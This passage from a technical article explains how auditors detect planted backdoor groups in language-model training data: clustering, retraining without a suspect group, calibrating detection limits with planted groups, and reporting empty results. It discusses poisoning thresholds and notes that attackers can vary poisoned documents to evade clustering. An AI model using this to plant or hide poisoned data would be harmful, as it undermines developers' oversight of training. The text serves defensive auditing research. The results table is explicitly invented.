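The number of clusters is the remaining arbitrary choice. An auditor might run the clustering with 100, 200, 400 and 800 clusters and check where the suspicious examples fall each time. A real group may split as the number rises, but each piece should contain few examples from outside the group.

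Stability can't identify the target, because a group of French documents would pass all these checks.

### Removing the group and retraining

A causal test is more informative. The auditor removes the group, trains the model again and checks whether the behaviour has gone.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) compared ways to judge a suspicious cluster of images. One was the silhouette score, which measures how well separated two clusters are. Most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15 and clean ones at most 0.11, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09. Another method, which worked in every experiment, was to retrain the network without the cluster and then use it to classify the cluster's images. If the retrained network gives most of them a label different from the one in the data, someone has probably changed the labels.

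*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a removal test on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Tülu 3, a language model with public fine-tuning data, sometimes denies true facts. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replies that he didn't. Murray and colleagues connected this to about 250 examples that correctly reject false claims in the same format, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. When they trained models with fewer of these examples, or added examples that accept true claims, the models denied fewer true facts. When they left out the larger dataset that the 250 came from, about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back, the model denied even fewer, which suggests that the 250 examples were only part of the cause.

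The full fine-tuning set has about 940,000 examples, so m/√n is 0.26, almost the same as in the running example with n at a million. An eigenvector could reveal this group only if ρ/s were above 3.9. Murray and colleagues started from the model's wrong answers, so they didn't have to search blindly.

Retraining results vary by chance, so one run isn't enough. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace behaviour to training data, corrupted facts, for example by replacing Italy with Canada. It then removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each fact and averaged the results of five retrained models. An auditor should also retrain after removing 250 random examples, and again after removing 250 ordinary examples of the same length and format.

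If the behaviour persists, the group may still be part of the cause. Suppose an attacker planted 500 documents and the search found 250. Judging by the experiments of Souly and colleagues, the other 250 would be enough to keep the backdoor working. The behaviour can also disappear when the search has missed some of the documents. If the attacker planted 250 and the search found 200, the remaining 50 would probably be too few to keep the backdoor working.

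An auditor who doesn't know what the group teaches can set aside 50 of its members, then train one model with the other 200 and a second with none of the group. If the first model predicts the 50 much better, the 200 taught it something that the 50 share. For pretraining, the auditor may have to use small models in place of large ones. This is reasonable for simple backdoors, since the number of documents needed to create one barely depends on model size.

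### Planting groups to measure the detection limit

The eigenvector formula assumes a simple background. The auditor can test what a search detects in practice by planting groups of known size in the real data and counting how often the search finds them. Astronomers routinely do this by adding the signals of simulated planets to their measurements of a star.

*Scaling K2. IV. A Uniform Planet Sample for Campaigns 1-8 and 10-18* (2021) notes that adding the signals after cleaning the data is the easiest approach but the least accurate, because it doesn't account for signals that the cleaning would have removed. An auditor would be taking the equivalent shortcut by computing gradients for the planted examples on a model that never trained on them. A full test adds the examples before training and repeats every later step, including compression and filtering.

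The auditor also needs a strict definition of success. *Limits on Planetary Companions from Doppler Surveys of Nearby Stars* (2016) describes artificial planets that were far too faint to detect but were counted as found because the star's own magnetic cycle happened to match them. In the same way, if the planted examples are French recipes, a search that returns all the French documents should not count as finding them. One possible rule requires the returned list to contain at least half of the planted group, and planted examples to make up at least half of the list.

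The table shows an invented experiment with n = 10,000, ρ = s on average and vectors of 2,500 dimensions. The predictions come from the formulas for vectors and assume that the auditor takes every example more than three standard deviations above the background. **The numbers in the last column are invented.**

| Planted examples | Signal ratio | Predicted share of members found | Trials in which the search found the group (invented) |
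|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | about 0% | 0 of 40 |
| 50 | 0.5 | about 0% | 1 of 40 |
| 100 | 1 | about 0% | 9 of 40 |
| 200 | 2 | 99% | 33 of 40 |
| 400 | 4 | over 99% | 40 of 40 |

To estimate the sizes in between, the auditor can fit an S-shaped curve, as *Upper Limits on Gravitational Waves from Scorpius X-1* (2017) does for artificial gravitational-wave signals:

chance of recovery = 1/(1 + e^(−α(ln m − β))).

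The best fit here is about α = 4.1 and β = 4.9. The search finds half of the groups at a size of about 135 and 90% at about 230, so the auditor would report 230 as the detection limit. With 40 trials per size, the uncertainty range for that limit is roughly 190 to 280, and more trials between 150 and 300 would narrow it.

According to the formula, the eigenvector starts to carry information at 100 members, and the cutoff picks out half of the members at about 120. The invented limit is nearly twice that. The search also improves gradually with group size, finding some groups of 100 and missing some of 200. This would happen if ρ varied from group to group, or if some groups lay along noisy background directions.

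Repeating the calibration at a larger n is safer than assuming that the limit grows in proportion to √n. Under that assumption, a limit of 230 at n = 10,000 would become 2,300 at a million, but with a structured background it could grow in proportion to n and reach 23,000. At n = 1,000,000, one training run can hold a group of each of the five sizes, since together they total only 775 examples.

Calibration also helps judge a cluster that the search finds. *TESS Investigation -- Demographics of Young Exoplanets (TI-DYE) III* (2025) points out that a signal is more likely to be a false alarm if the search rarely recovers artificial signals like it. Based on the invented table, a cluster of 30 examples would be more suspect than one of 300, unless its members were unusually similar.

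### Planted groups may be too easy to find

People who plant examples tend to make them alike, often by filling in a template or asking one model to write them all. This raises ρ.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) searched for signs of training in 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking. They compared each model's activations with the original model's on the first few words of unrelated web pages. An AI agent given these differences identified the general topic of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with them. When they mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the training data, the agents mostly failed. Broad chat training also left few traces or none.

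They did not cluster training data, but the same bias could affect a calibration. An auditor should therefore plant varied groups, with different wording, authors and replies, and measure ρ for each. If a group with ρ = s is detectable at 230 members, the formula suggests that one with ρ = s/2 would need about 460. An attacker who knows the method can also write poisoned documents that have less in common than the planted ones.

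### Why most flagged examples are innocent

Calibration measures how often a search finds its targets, but an auditor also has to read the examples it flags. Suppose a filter flags 99% of 250 targets among 1,000,000 examples and 1% of the rest. It flags about 248 targets and 9,998 other examples, so only 2.4% of the flagged set are targets.

For half of the flagged examples to be targets, the auditor's filter must be 3,999 times as likely to flag a target as an innocent example. If it catches 99% of targets, it can flag only about one innocent example in 4,000. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) derives this kind of requirement for predictions of violent crime, where a base rate of 1% requires a ratio of 99.

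A detector with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector with an AUC of 0.879 that raised 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. At the same attack rate, 11.7% of its alerts were correct if all the innocent cases were ordinary, and 3.9% were correct if they all resembled attacks.

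A flagged set with 2.4% targets is still useful. An auditor who read 100 randomly chosen flagged examples would have a 91% chance of seeing at least one target, though one target might not be enough to recognise the pattern. Clustering the flagged set would help more, because the filter has shrunk the pool about a hundredfold and kept nearly all the targets. Clustering only works if the remaining non-target examples don't form clusters of their own.

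### Reporting an empty result

An empty result is stronger evidence against a large cluster than a small one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that someone planted a group of 230 examples, and the search finds 90% of such groups. If the search finds nothing, that chance falls to about 1%. For a group of 50, which the invented search found once in 40 trials, the chance falls only from 10% to 9.8%.

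*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports a negative result along with how strong a signal its test could detect. The researchers added an artificial signal of known strength to their measurements, and their test detected it reliably only once it was about 7.7 times as strong as what they had observed. They therefore claim nothing about weaker signals or signals of a different kind from the one they added.

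A report of an empty search should include:

- the number of examples searched, n, and any filtering beforehand
- the kernel, including the model, the layers, the compression and any whitening
- the estimated similarity noise s, and the excess similarity ρ of the planted groups
- the detection limit, with its uncertainty and the definition of success
- the behaviours that the planted groups represented

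In the invented experiment, the researchers could report that their search would have found 90% of groups of about 230 examples among 10,000, if the groups' excess similarity was about 0.02. If all the planted groups were backdoors with a fixed reply, the researchers should also say that they did not test the search on backdoors with varied replies.
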